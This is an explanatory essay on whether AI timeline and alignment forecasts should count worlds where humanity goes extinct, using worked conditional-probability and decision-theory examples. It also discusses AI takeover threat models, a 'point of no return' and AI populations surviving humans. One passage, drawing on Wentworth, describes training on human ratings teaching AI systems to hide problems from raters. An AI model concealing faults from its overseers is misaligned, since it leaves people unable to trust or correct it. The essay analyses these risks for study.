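# Should AI benchmarks and alignment forecasts count the worlds where humanity is extinct?

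## What it means to condition a forecast on human survival

Forecasters try to predict when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability, and whether those systems will be safe when they do. Some people who make or use these forecasts also think that advanced AI may kill everyone. A forecast about 2035 covers every way the years until then might go, including some in which nobody is alive in 2035 to look at the result. Forecasters have to decide whether to include those futures in their numbers.

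One view is that benchmark results are irrelevant on any timeline that ends in extinction, because nobody will remain to use them. David Krueger, who researches AI safety at the University of Montreal, came close to stating this in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). Responding to a survey about how societies can become resilient to AI, he objected that its questions "seem premised on the continued existence of humans" and wrote that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He was writing about resilience, not measurement, and concluded that the world needs an international ban on developing more powerful AI. The view about benchmarks applies the same reasoning to a narrower activity.

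The reply is that the future continues after the last human dies. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most other disasters on that scale would destroy civilization outright, whereas after an AI takeover it would continue, "just under AI control rather than human control". The post is about the moral value of such a future, which is a separate and much harder question, but forecasting needs only the factual claim that civilization would continue. If machines are still running in 2035, they will either have a given capability or not, so a forecast about it will be right or wrong even if no one is around to check.

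A person could accept both arguments, because the objection concerns how a forecast is used and the reply concerns whether it is true. A forecaster with a consistent set of beliefs can also give several very different probabilities for the same event, depending on which futures the calculation includes.

### Benchmarks, timelines and alignment forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. The research organisation METR, for instance, gives AI models software tasks and measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. A result like this is a fact about the present, and it becomes relevant to 2035 only when somebody uses it as evidence in a forecast.

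People in the field usually call a forecast of AI's arrival a timeline, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. A proper timeline is a probability distribution over many possible dates, though the word suggests a single one. The most common subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, but definitions vary. The RAND report defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. A panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a stricter test: a commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every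 primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Alignment forecasts try to predict whether, and by when, AI systems will reliably do what their developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against what humans intend or value, or against their norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Alignment forecasts are more closely tied to survival than capability forecasts are, because most people in this dispute see misaligned AI as the likely cause of extinction.

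### Conditioning

It helps to picture a probability as a share of possible worlds, where a possible world is one complete way that things might go. Roll a fair die and there are six equally likely worlds, one of which shows a two, so the probability of a two is 1/6. Now suppose the number is even. Only three worlds remain (two, four and six), and the probability of a two is 1/3. Nothing happened to the die. The condition removed half the worlds, and the rest had to grow in proportion so that their probabilities again summed to one. That operation is conditioning. In symbols, the probability of A given B is

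P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

An unconditional probability is one over all the worlds, with nothing removed.

Published timelines already mix conditional and unconditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, on the definition above, will exist before 2100. The median date of 2050 applies only to the worlds in which AGI does arrive this century. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%. This figure is approximate because the two medians need not come from the same experts. On the same condition, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which is about 60% unconditionally. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% sometime after the headline date of 2050 but before 2065.

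It also matters which event is the condition and which is being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four AI models forecast disasters. In September 2026, their combined estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, meaning one that kills at least 10% of the world's population, was 0.47%. When each model assumed that the top score on an index of AI capabilities would match the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated risk rose by a factor of 1.42. This is a forecast of disaster conditional on AI capabilities, whereas the dispute about extinction worlds concerns forecasts of the state of AI conditional on human survival.

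Survival is also an unusual condition for a forecast. Sarma and colleagues advise forecasters to organise their work around conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. A government can choose a policy and use the matching forecast, whereas survival is an outcome that depends partly on the developments being forecast.

### A worked example

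Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 0.6 probability that AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. If it does arrive, the probability that humans are extinct by the end of 2035 is 0.5. In this example, nothing else can cause extinction. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and AGI arrives in 60 of them. Humans go extinct in half of those 60, which leaves 30 worlds with AGI and no humans, and 30 with both. AGI does not arrive in the other 40, and humans are alive in all of them, assuming nothing else causes extinction.

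| | Humans alive at the end of 2035 | Humans extinct by then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2035 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No AGI by 2035 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A forecaster can do three things with the right-hand group of 30.

Including the extinction worlds leaves the full table in place. AGI arrives in 60 worlds out of 100, and the probability is 0.6.

Excluding the worlds where humanity is extinct removes 30 worlds and leaves 70. AGI arrives in 30 of those 70, so the probability of AGI given survival is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

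Conditioning on extinction keeps 30 of the 100 worlds. AGI arrives in all 30, so the probability of AGI given extinction is 0.3/0.3 = 1. This result follows from the assumption that only AGI can kill everyone, so it is not evidence that AGI is coming.

The three answers are consistent. Weighting each conditional answer by the share of worlds it covers gives the original figure: 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. Two people who share every belief in the table could still think they disagree about the pace of AI research if one quotes 0.6 and the other quotes 0.43.

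The gap widens as the forecaster grows more pessimistic. If the probability of AGI stays at 0.6 but the probability of extinction given AGI rises to 0.9, 54 of 100 worlds end in extinction. AGI arrives in only 6 of the 46 that survive, so the probability of AGI given survival is 0.13. If the probability of extinction given AGI is 0.99, it falls to about 0.015. So someone who thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2035, and is nearly certain it would be fatal, should also say that if people are alive then, AGI almost certainly has not arrived.

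The effect can be even larger for alignment forecasts. Suppose that, in the original table, aligned AGI never causes extinction and misaligned AGI always does, before the end of 2035. The chance that AGI is aligned is then 0.5 over all worlds with AGI, but 1 over the worlds that have both AGI and living humans. A forecast of successful alignment that leaves out the extinction worlds would be 1 by construction, so it would contain no information about how hard alignment is.

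People argue for each way of selecting worlds, though they are often thinking more about plans than probabilities. *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed giving more planning weight to futures in which humanity survives. One commenter agreed to the extent that "in futures that are totally doomed, it's worthless to try anything". Another asked why one should not do the opposite and keep only the futures where alignment fails, since those "need you to work on them". Both comments are about where effort does the most good, which doesn't determine whether to report the probability of AGI as 0.6 or 0.43.

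### What "already dead" can mean

The phrase "we would already be dead" comes up often in arguments of this kind, and it has at least three meanings.

A world where humanity is extinct can mean one where humans die out before the capability arrives. A pandemic might kill everyone in 2031, and then AGI would probably never arrive. Or a less general AI might kill everyone and keep improving itself until it becomes AGI. The worked example has no such worlds because it assumes that only AGI can cause extinction, so people are always alive when AGI arrives.

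An extinction world can be one where humans are extinct by the time the forecast is due to be settled. For example, AGI arrives in 2032, everyone dies in 2034, and the forecast is about the end of 2035. All 30 extinction worlds in the table are of this type. The people in them saw AGI arrive and could have run benchmarks on it, but died before the deadline. The question's wording can then matter a lot. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the expert panel agree that it exists. If AGI killed the panel before they agreed, the question would resolve as if AGI had never arrived. In the worked example, a rule that required a living panel at the end of 2035 would put the probability of "yes" at 0.3, the share of all worlds with both AGI and survivors. That compares with 0.6 for AGI across all worlds and 0.43 among worlds with survivors.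 Scoring and betting on such questions raise further problems.

It can also mean that humans are alive but can do nothing to prevent extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch relies on this distinction in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He gives a 28% chance that developments before 2030 will "seal our fate", with all humans dead before 2040. He gives a further 50% chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI, with the last of them dying between 2040 and 2050. On his view, there could be years in which extinction is certain but billions of people are still alive, running benchmarks and settling forecasts.

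Conditioning on survival at a stated date keeps the doomed worlds, since the people in them are still alive then. Suppose that 10 of the 30 worlds in the table with both AGI and living humans are doomed, and none of the worlds without AGI are. Conditioning on survival at the end of 2035 still gives a probability of AGI of 30/70, or 0.43. A forecaster who also excluded the doomed worlds would get 20/60, or 0.33. A forecast "conditional on survival" is therefore ambiguous unless it states how long humans must survive.

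They also need to specify what must survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without meaningful control of their future. If a small population survives, humanity is not extinct. The paper also warns against directly combining estimates that rest on different conditions, time spans or endpoints. The dashboard defines a catastrophe as an event that kills a tenth of the population. Excluding every such catastrophe would exclude worlds where more than seven billion people are alive and benchmarks are still useful.

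### What else changes with the condition

Removing the extinction worlds changes the probability of AGI and also leaves a selected group of worlds. The less likely survival was, the stranger those worlds are. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, another LessWrong post, gives examples of what a pessimist should expect to find among them: terrorists have attacked the datacentres and halted AI development, or a collapse of civilization has destroyed most human knowledge. If survival depended entirely on the random starting values of one training run, the surviving worlds would look ordinary in every other respect, but the author expects the odd worlds to dominate on most views.

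Conditioning on human survival can change even beliefs with no obvious link to AI. In the post's example, a person is unsure whether animals matter morally as much as humans do, and whether anyone can build a machine as smart as a human. Both questions partly depend on whether humans are somehow special, which the person is also unsure about. Survival is more likely if such machines are impossible, so conditioning on survival makes it more likely that humans are special. This lowers the person's confidence that animals matter as much as humans do from 59% to 34%, even though the person has learned nothing new about animals. The arithmetic is sound, but probably few people who say "assuming we survive" intend this result.

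Surveys do not always make clear what they want respondents to assume. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,714 people were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents could have excluded the worlds in which disaster stops research and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, or they could have imagined that such disasters do not happen and left their other expectations unchanged. Scott Garrabrant argued in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* that most people do the second calculation when asked for the first.

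That leaves three candidates for what a forecaster should report. An unconditional forecast counts every possible world, including those where humanity is extinct. A survival-conditional forecast counts only the worlds where humans are alive at a stated date, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. A catastrophe-removed forecast comes from a model where the catastrophe cannot happen and everything else is unchanged.

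## The case for leaving extinction worlds out

People usually measure an AI system so that somebody can act on the result. A regulator might delay a release, or a researcher might switch projects. A result that arrives after everyone is dead cannot improve any human decision. This is the best reason for leaving extinction worlds out, and it applies to forecasts too.

The cutoff is the last decision that could have changed the outcome, which may come well before extinction. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks it might fall years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI. A benchmark result that arrived after that day would not help much.

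### What a measurement is worth

Decision theory makes this precise. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* lays out a choice as a table. Each row is an act, which the agent controls. Each column is a state, meaning a fact beyond her control that may affect how the act turns out. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the value of each outcome in its row by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

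EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and U(a, s) is the value of act a in that state. She should choose the act with the highest total. The decision value of a measurement is how much her expected utility rises if she can see the result before choosing.

Suppose a company believes that releasing its new AI model has a 0.2 probability of killing everyone. A safe release is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and withholding the model is worth 70 whether or not it is dangerous. (The numbers in this and later examples are invented unless a source is named.) Releasing the model has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is more than 70, so the company releases it.

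Now suppose the company has a perfect safety test. The model has a 0.8 chance of passing, in which case the company releases it and gets 100. Otherwise the company holds it back and gets 70. The expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, so the test is worth 14.

If the company runs the same test the day after an irreversible release, the expected utility is still 80 and the test is worth nothing. A test before the release would also be worth nothing if the company intended to release the model whatever the result.

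### Why doomed worlds drop out

The same reasoning supports ignoring whole worlds when choosing between actions. To compare actions a and b, subtract one expected utility from the other:

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(s) × [U(a, s) − U(b, s)]

If both actions have the same payoff in a state, the bracket is zero and the state contributes nothing. This seems to be true of a doomed world, where humans are alive but cannot prevent extinction.

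Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects and thinks 30% of worlds are doomed. In the other worlds, the first project is worth 50 and the second is worth 40. If she counts every world and values extinction at 0, the projects are worth 35 and 28. The first project wins whether or not she counts the doomed worlds, and it would still win if 99% of worlds were doomed. How bad she thinks extinction is doesn't matter either, because valuing it at minus a million would lower both projects' values by the same amount.

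The sound central point in the case for exclusion is that even a very pessimistic person can make good choices while thinking only about the worlds that are not doomed.

The argument for leaving extinction worlds out is closely related to a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If someone would prefer an act whether she learned that an event will happen or that it won't, she should prefer it without knowing. Savage's example was a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. As WordDisk's *Sure thing principle* explains, Richard Jeffrey and later Judea Pearl showed that the rule is valid only if the act does not affect the probability of the event. The businessman's purchase meets this condition because it doesn't change who wins the election. Plans for advanced AI may not meet it, since they may well change whether humanity survives,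 and many of them are designed to do so.

### When the plan affects who survives

Suppose a government must choose between two plans. Plan A gives humanity a 60% chance of survival and a future worth 90 if it survives. Plan B gives a 30% chance of survival and a future worth 100. Extinction is worth 0.

Plan B scores higher than plan A, 100 to 90, if we count only the worlds where humanity survives. If we count all worlds and value extinction at zero, we multiply each score by the plan's chance of survival, which gives plan A 0.6 × 90 = 54 and plan B 0.3 × 100 = 30. Plan B would then score higher only if the future it produced, given survival, were worth more than 180.

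The survival-conditional comparison fails because it removes different worlds for each plan. It drops 40 of 100 worlds for plan A and 70 for plan B, so the additional extinctions under plan B never count against that plan. The proper way to drop worlds is to sort them by what would happen under both plans. In the table below, humanity survives under plan A in every world where it survives under plan B.

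| | Worlds | Value under plan A | Value under plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive under either plan | 30 | 90 | 100 |
| Humans survive only under plan A | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| Humans go extinct under either plan | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all worlds | 100 | 54 | 30 |

The government can safely ignore the 40 worlds where humans go extinct under either plan. Over the remaining 60, plan A averages 90 and plan B averages 50, so plan A is better by the same ratio as before. It would be a mistake to also ignore the 30 worlds in the middle row, because humans survive there under plan A but go extinct under plan B.

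The survival probabilities in this calculation also have to reflect the plan's effect on survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes acts that are a sign of a good outcome from acts that help cause it. Suppose plan A does nothing, but cautious governments tend to choose it and also tend to survive for unrelated reasons. Governments with plan A would then survive more often than others, but a reckless government would gain nothing by copying them.

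The company with the safety test faces the same problem. The test was worth 14 (0.2 × 70), all of it from the 20% of worlds in which an untested release would have killed everyone. If the company ignores those worlds because nobody would be left to care about the result, it sees a choice between 100 for releasing and 70 for holding back, with no danger for the test to detect. The test would then be worth nothing to it, and it would release the model untested.

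Some timelines may end in extinction because nobody ran the right test or because nobody acted on the result. A result obtained while people can still act may prevent the extinction, so it is wrong to claim that benchmark results do not matter on timelines that end this way.

The same split appears in practical advice about AI. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill separate two ways of improving the long-term future. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. The second is to make the future better if no takeover happens, which is worth that improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

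Plans A and B fit this scheme if extinction replaces takeover. Suppose that with neither plan, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving and its future is worth 90 if it does, for an expected value of 27. Plan A doubles the chance of survival, which adds 27 to the expected value. Plan B raises the value of a surviving future from 90 to 100, which adds 3. If we count only the worlds where humanity survives, plan A adds nothing and plan B adds 10, so plan A gets no credit for making survival more likely.

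### Playing to win from a losing position

People who think extinction is very likely have argued about how to plan for it, and some of their advice sounds like leaving the extinction worlds out. Much of the argument began with a post on 1 April 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive AI and suggested that people aim to help it "die with dignity". The post's title was partly a joke, but he still asked people to fight for survival, because he defined a dignified action as one that raises humanity's log odds of surviving.

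The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 67% also adds about one bit, but increases expected utility by about 167 times as much. Log odds can keep a pessimist motivated, but they are a poor measure of an improvement's value.

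Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with the goal but found the slogan demotivating. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card or event that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains little by trying to lose more slowly. She should instead work out what would have to happen to make a win possible and play as though it might happen, ignoring the hands she would lose however she played them.

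Yudkowsky had already warned against one version of this reasoning, in which someone with a clever scheme dismisses every objection on the grounds that if the scheme fails, everyone is dead anyway. In his experience, people who assume one "comfortable improbability" go on to assume away other unpleasant facts, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real. He thought that if expected utility could ever justify staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once. Each further assumption shrinks the odds, so five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, are all true in only about 0.24% of worlds.

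He also expected that few of the surviving worlds would be ones where a desperate scheme had worked. He thought it more likely that people had kept working on the problem as it really appeared to them, some part of the pessimistic picture had turned out to be wrong, and they were in a position to take advantage of that.

Ladish says he isn't encouraging people to assume convenient improbabilities, though he admits his slogan risks doing so. He distinguishes them from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". If any successful plan needs several things to go right, he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them, even if the others probably won't go right. The distinction holds up because humanity can't survive without a truly necessary step, so work on that step helps in every world where survival is possible. A favourite scheme helps only in the worlds where that scheme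 is the answer, and may do damage in the rest.

The commenters under Ladish's post were less sure that people could tell the two apart. Joe Collman pointed out that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. People might ruin chances they had never noticed. Suppose a drastic scheme would save one world in a hundred but wreck humanity's prospects in three others that would have survived. Someone who regards the other 99 worlds as lost will count the scheme as a gain of one world, when it actually causes a net loss of two.

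Another commenter worried that a player looking only for the best remaining out has no reason to check how much it helps. A painful measure might be worth taking if it improved the odds of survival by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. The example of the researcher with two projects shows how this undermines the drop-out argument. Suppose the better project uses up years that she would rather spend with her family, which she counts as a loss of 5. If 30% of worlds are doomed, the project's expected advantage is 7, which outweighs the loss, but if 99% are doomed, the advantage is only 0.1, which doesn't. If she leaves out the doomed worlds, she always counts the advantage as 10. This is a mistake because she gives up those years in the doomed worlds too, so the two projects no longer have the same payoff there.

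Another objection was practical. A hundred people each playing to their own outs might spend much of their time working against one another. Ladish replied to his critics that he was more worried about people giving up on finding good plans. He had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail. That is one anecdote, but people's beliefs about which worlds are lost do affect how hard they work in the others, and the arithmetic doesn't include this effect.

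### Working for the worlds that go badly by default

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth gave nearly the opposite advice. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this process is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the worlds where it isn't enough.

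Wentworth's argument uses the same subtraction as the case for ignoring doomed worlds. If humanity survives no matter which safety project a researcher picks, the difference in survival between projects is zero, and that world drops out of the comparison. A researcher who cares about survival can therefore ignore worlds where humanity survives regardless, as well as those where it dies regardless. The remaining worlds are those where humanity dies by default but somebody could prevent it, and a survival-conditional forecast removes many of them.

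Wentworth's examples of failure show why measurement matters in these worlds. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings of its behaviour has the same flaw, because it fixes some problems and teaches the system to hide others from the raters. Other problems aren't hidden but take too long to appear. Laboratory tests of leaded petrol, for example, could not have revealed harms that took decades of mass use to become obvious. In a world with hidden or slow problems, a better test might be one of the few things that could change the outcome.

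Ladish and Wentworth disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ladish looks for worlds where humanity could still win, while Wentworth looks for worlds where it will lose if nobody does anything unusual. The 30 worlds that only plan A saves fit both descriptions.

Wentworth's advice depends on a fairly sharp division between worlds where iteration works by default and worlds where it fails. If iteration usually helps to some degree, there may be many worlds where ordinary commercial testing falls slightly short and some extra work of the same kind would be enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response, considers one such path, which starts with a somewhat powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully iterates towards one that fully does. The response also says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. Wentworth's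 examples make it plausible that iteration can fail, but they can't show how many worlds lie close to the dividing line. Also, a world that is going badly deserves more effort only if somebody can improve it.

### Giving a world more weight without believing it more likely

None of these arguments gives anyone a reason to change a probability, though the arithmetic can make it look as if they do.

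An article in the newsletter Multiplier, for example, estimates when work on AI policy will matter most. It starts with rough estimates from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of when people will make the important decisions about AI. It then multiplies each period's probability by a guess at its leverage, meaning how much one person's work could affect the outcome if the important decisions fall in that period. Earlier periods get a higher multiplier because fewer people will have had time to start working on the problem and because it is clearer which companies and politicians will matter. Finally, the author rescales the results to sum to 100%.

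| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important decisions | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Leverage multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Product | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share after rescaling | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

This changes the advice for someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worth it on the first row of figures but not on the last, where the student would miss the years with the most leverage.

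The author's beliefs about the future are the same in both rows. The 44% is a planning weight, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance of powerful AI before 2029. Conditioning on survival has the same form, with a multiplier of 1 for worlds where humans survive and 0 for the rest. It is therefore easy to choose which worlds to work for and then mistake the result for a forecast.

Weights also depend on who is using them, which probabilities shouldn't. Forethought suggests that researchers who can start work immediately may have the most leverage over takeover risk if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, whereas donors may have more if it happens by 2035, since new projects need time to absorb funding. A researcher and a donor could therefore agree on how likely automation is to arrive by each date and still sensibly plan for different dates. The weights are also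 much less certain than the tables suggest. *Multiplier* adapts its leverage figures from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be completely wrong.

An August 2026 argument over funding shows how easily claims about probability can be confused with claims about what is worth doing. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* defends work on using reproductive genetics to produce more intelligent people, which would take decades to have an effect. It argues that nobody should be so confident that AGI will arrive within a decade or two, a claim about probability that can be tested against evidence of AI progress. It also argues that the work would have a large positive impact even if AGI probably will arrive soon. A reader could reject the first argument but accept the second, and fund the research without changing their AGI timeline.

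### Who acts on capability measurements

Many people read AI measurements besides those who want to prevent extinction, the only readers considered so far. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who contributed a task to METR's test suite, examines who has used METR's best-known result, the graph of how long a task AI systems can complete. AI safety researchers use it to plan their work. But the essay also cites a *New York Times* article on how techno-optimists had seized on the graph, an article in *The Atlantic* on whether AI is a bubble, and a January 2026 post by the venture capital firm Sequoia, which treated the trend as the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay concludes that the graph has probably brought more money into AI development and, on balance, has probably increased the risk of extinction.

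This conflicts with the simple account of decision value. For someone deciding alone, free information can't have negative value, since she can always ignore it. But it can when several people with different aims see the same result. A graph might help a safety researcher a little but help an investor speed up AI development a lot, and the researcher might then reasonably wish that nobody had published it.

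The author compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. In 2000, Gordon Moore called it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip companies invested enough to keep up with the curve. The author thinks the best counter-argument is that governments also seem to use the graph, and may represent the public better than companies do.

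A commenter on *measuring is not enough anymore* disputed the graph's influence because METR published it in March 2025, too late to affect models that companies had already released. The commenter also thought that AI abilities follow from computing power, data and research, regardless of what anyone wants or expects, which would make the trend more like a law of physics than Moore's law. The point about dates is correct, but the graph could still have affected investment after it was published. The comparison with physics is weaker, because investors decide how much computing power to buy.

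However, there is little evidence that the graph influenced investors. The essay relies on Sequoia's post and a remark by an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, that global stock markets had come to depend on the graph. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) also suspects that the graph influenced significant investment, but partly because of roon's remark, so this support is not fully independent. He is more definite that the AI safety community makes huge changes to its timelines and research priorities because of the graph.

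The commenter also gave an example of the measurement being used to judge safety. METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend six months beyond OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and concluded that, if the trend held, further development would pose a low risk of the threats it was considering. A worrying enough result could have given OpenAI or a regulator a reason to slow development while there was still time.

The graph helped to cause some of the extinction worlds if the essay is right about investors, and it might prevent some extinctions if the commenter is right about risk assessment. Either effect would make it matter in those worlds. The essay's author doesn't want METR to stop measuring, and praises its tests of how easily humans can monitor an AI system. To score well on those tests, a company has to make its systems easier to oversee, whereas it can extend their time horizon just by making them more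 capable.

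## The case for counting them because the future continues

If AI kills everyone in 2040, there will still be facts about 2041, such as whether datacentres are running and how capable any working AI systems are. A forecaster who ignores these facts leaves out part of what she expects to happen. A determined defender of this reply would add that people will probably be alive for some of the time the objector excludes, and that whatever comes after them could be very good or very bad.

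This case makes four claims: that statements about the time after extinction are true or false, that AI systems might keep running and improving after humans are gone, that extinction might come long after humans lose control, and that what exists afterwards might matter morally. A person could accept any one of these without the others. Someone who thinks benchmarks are useless in extinction worlds can grant the first two, because neither gives anyone a use for a forecast. The last two are harder for them to dismiss.

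### Truth with nobody left to check

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought truth did not depend on humanity's survival, although his philosophy might seem to support the objector's view that truth needs observers. He held that a distinction has meaning only if it makes a practical difference, and in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) he defined truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates will eventually agree. But he didn't think the investigators had to be human. If another species with the ability and inclination to investigate arose "after the extinction of our race", it would have to arrive at the same true opinion.

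Peirce also considered a universe in which all life has ended forever and atoms go on colliding. He answered that investigation would settle any question with a clear meaning if it went on long enough. This claim is conditional, so it can hold even when nobody is left to investigate. (On the more common view that a statement is true if it matches the facts, truth doesn't depend on observers at all.) Peirce then asked why anyone should care, given his own principle about practical differences. He conceded that it probably makes no difference whether we call a stone brilliant while it lies in darkness at the bottom of the ocean, though somebody might fish it up tomorrow. Someone who thinks that forecasts about extinction worlds are true but useless holds much the same position.

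Forecasters already answer questions about this period. *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is about when the last human will die. In late 2025 the median answer of its 71 forecasters was July 2046, with a range from July 2033 to 2084. This forecast is conditional on extinction, so it covers only worlds that a forecast conditional on survival to 2300 would exclude, and it doesn't measure how likely those worlds are. On another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), 142 forecasters gave a combined probability of 1.8%.

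Metaculus plans to settle the question about the last human on 1 January 2300, more than 250 years after the median date. If AI has killed everyone by then, the site won't be able to reward anyone for accuracy. But the last human will still have died on a particular day, and either a forecaster who said 2046 or one who said 2084 will have been closer to it.

A second question, Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve* (2022), covers the whole time that Earth remains habitable, and its 93 forecasters put the probability at 40%. There may be plenty of time for one to evolve. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* cites a 2021 modelling study suggesting that the atmosphere will contain very little oxygen in about a billion years, and multicellular life first appeared only about 600 million years ago. But geology notes from the University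 of Maryland argue that humanity arose through a long series of rare events that each depended on earlier ones, so technological intelligence is probably much less common than many astronomers have thought. The 40% is a guess about how to weigh these considerations. It is also unclear whether a civilization of machines would count as having evolved.

Metaculus has scheduled this question to resolve on 1 January 3001, about a millionth of the way through those billion years. If no new civilization had appeared by then, the site would still have no grounds for resolving the question as "no".

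A later civilization might be able to check some of our forecasts. According to the Maryland notes, humanity would leave behind fossil bodies, the remains of buildings and other artefacts, and chemical traces of industry. A geologist could probably work out roughly when people disappeared. She would be much less likely to recover an AI system's benchmark score from 2041, but on both Peirce's account and the ordinary one, there would still be a fact about what that score was.

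None of this troubles the objector much, since it doesn't give anyone a use for the forecast.

### Machines that keep going

Every datacentre might lose power within weeks of the last human death. No AI would then reach any further milestone, and the answer to every question about whether one did would be "no". AI could reach more milestones after extinction only if machines can keep themselves running.

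In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that fits this problem, which she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories they depend on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they depend on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. Later they would need new science, as they used up the easy sources of energy and materials.

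The self-sufficiency milestone has an advantage over most definitions of AGI because Cotra defined it by what would happen in our absence. OpenAI's definition, which she quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is hard to say what that means when there are no humans to outperform and no human economy to determine which work is valuable. A forecaster could compare the AI with, say, the workforce of 2025 instead, but she would have to make that change to the definition explicit.

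Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* was about robots. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a company whose sidewalk delivery robots worked well and looked ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He thinks a humanoid robot would need far better hands than today's and would have to run for years without constant repair. Cotra suspects robots are mostly held back by the AI that controls them, which is improving quickly. She also thinks very intelligent AIs might bypass humanoid robots by inventing small self-replicating machines.

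Lee also argues that AIs might struggle to restart semiconductor factories if all humans died at once, because so much of what the industry's workers know isn't written down. He thinks that if those workers vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge by then, since doing so is profitable, and that capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. Neither has much direct evidence, since no industrial economy has ever run without people.

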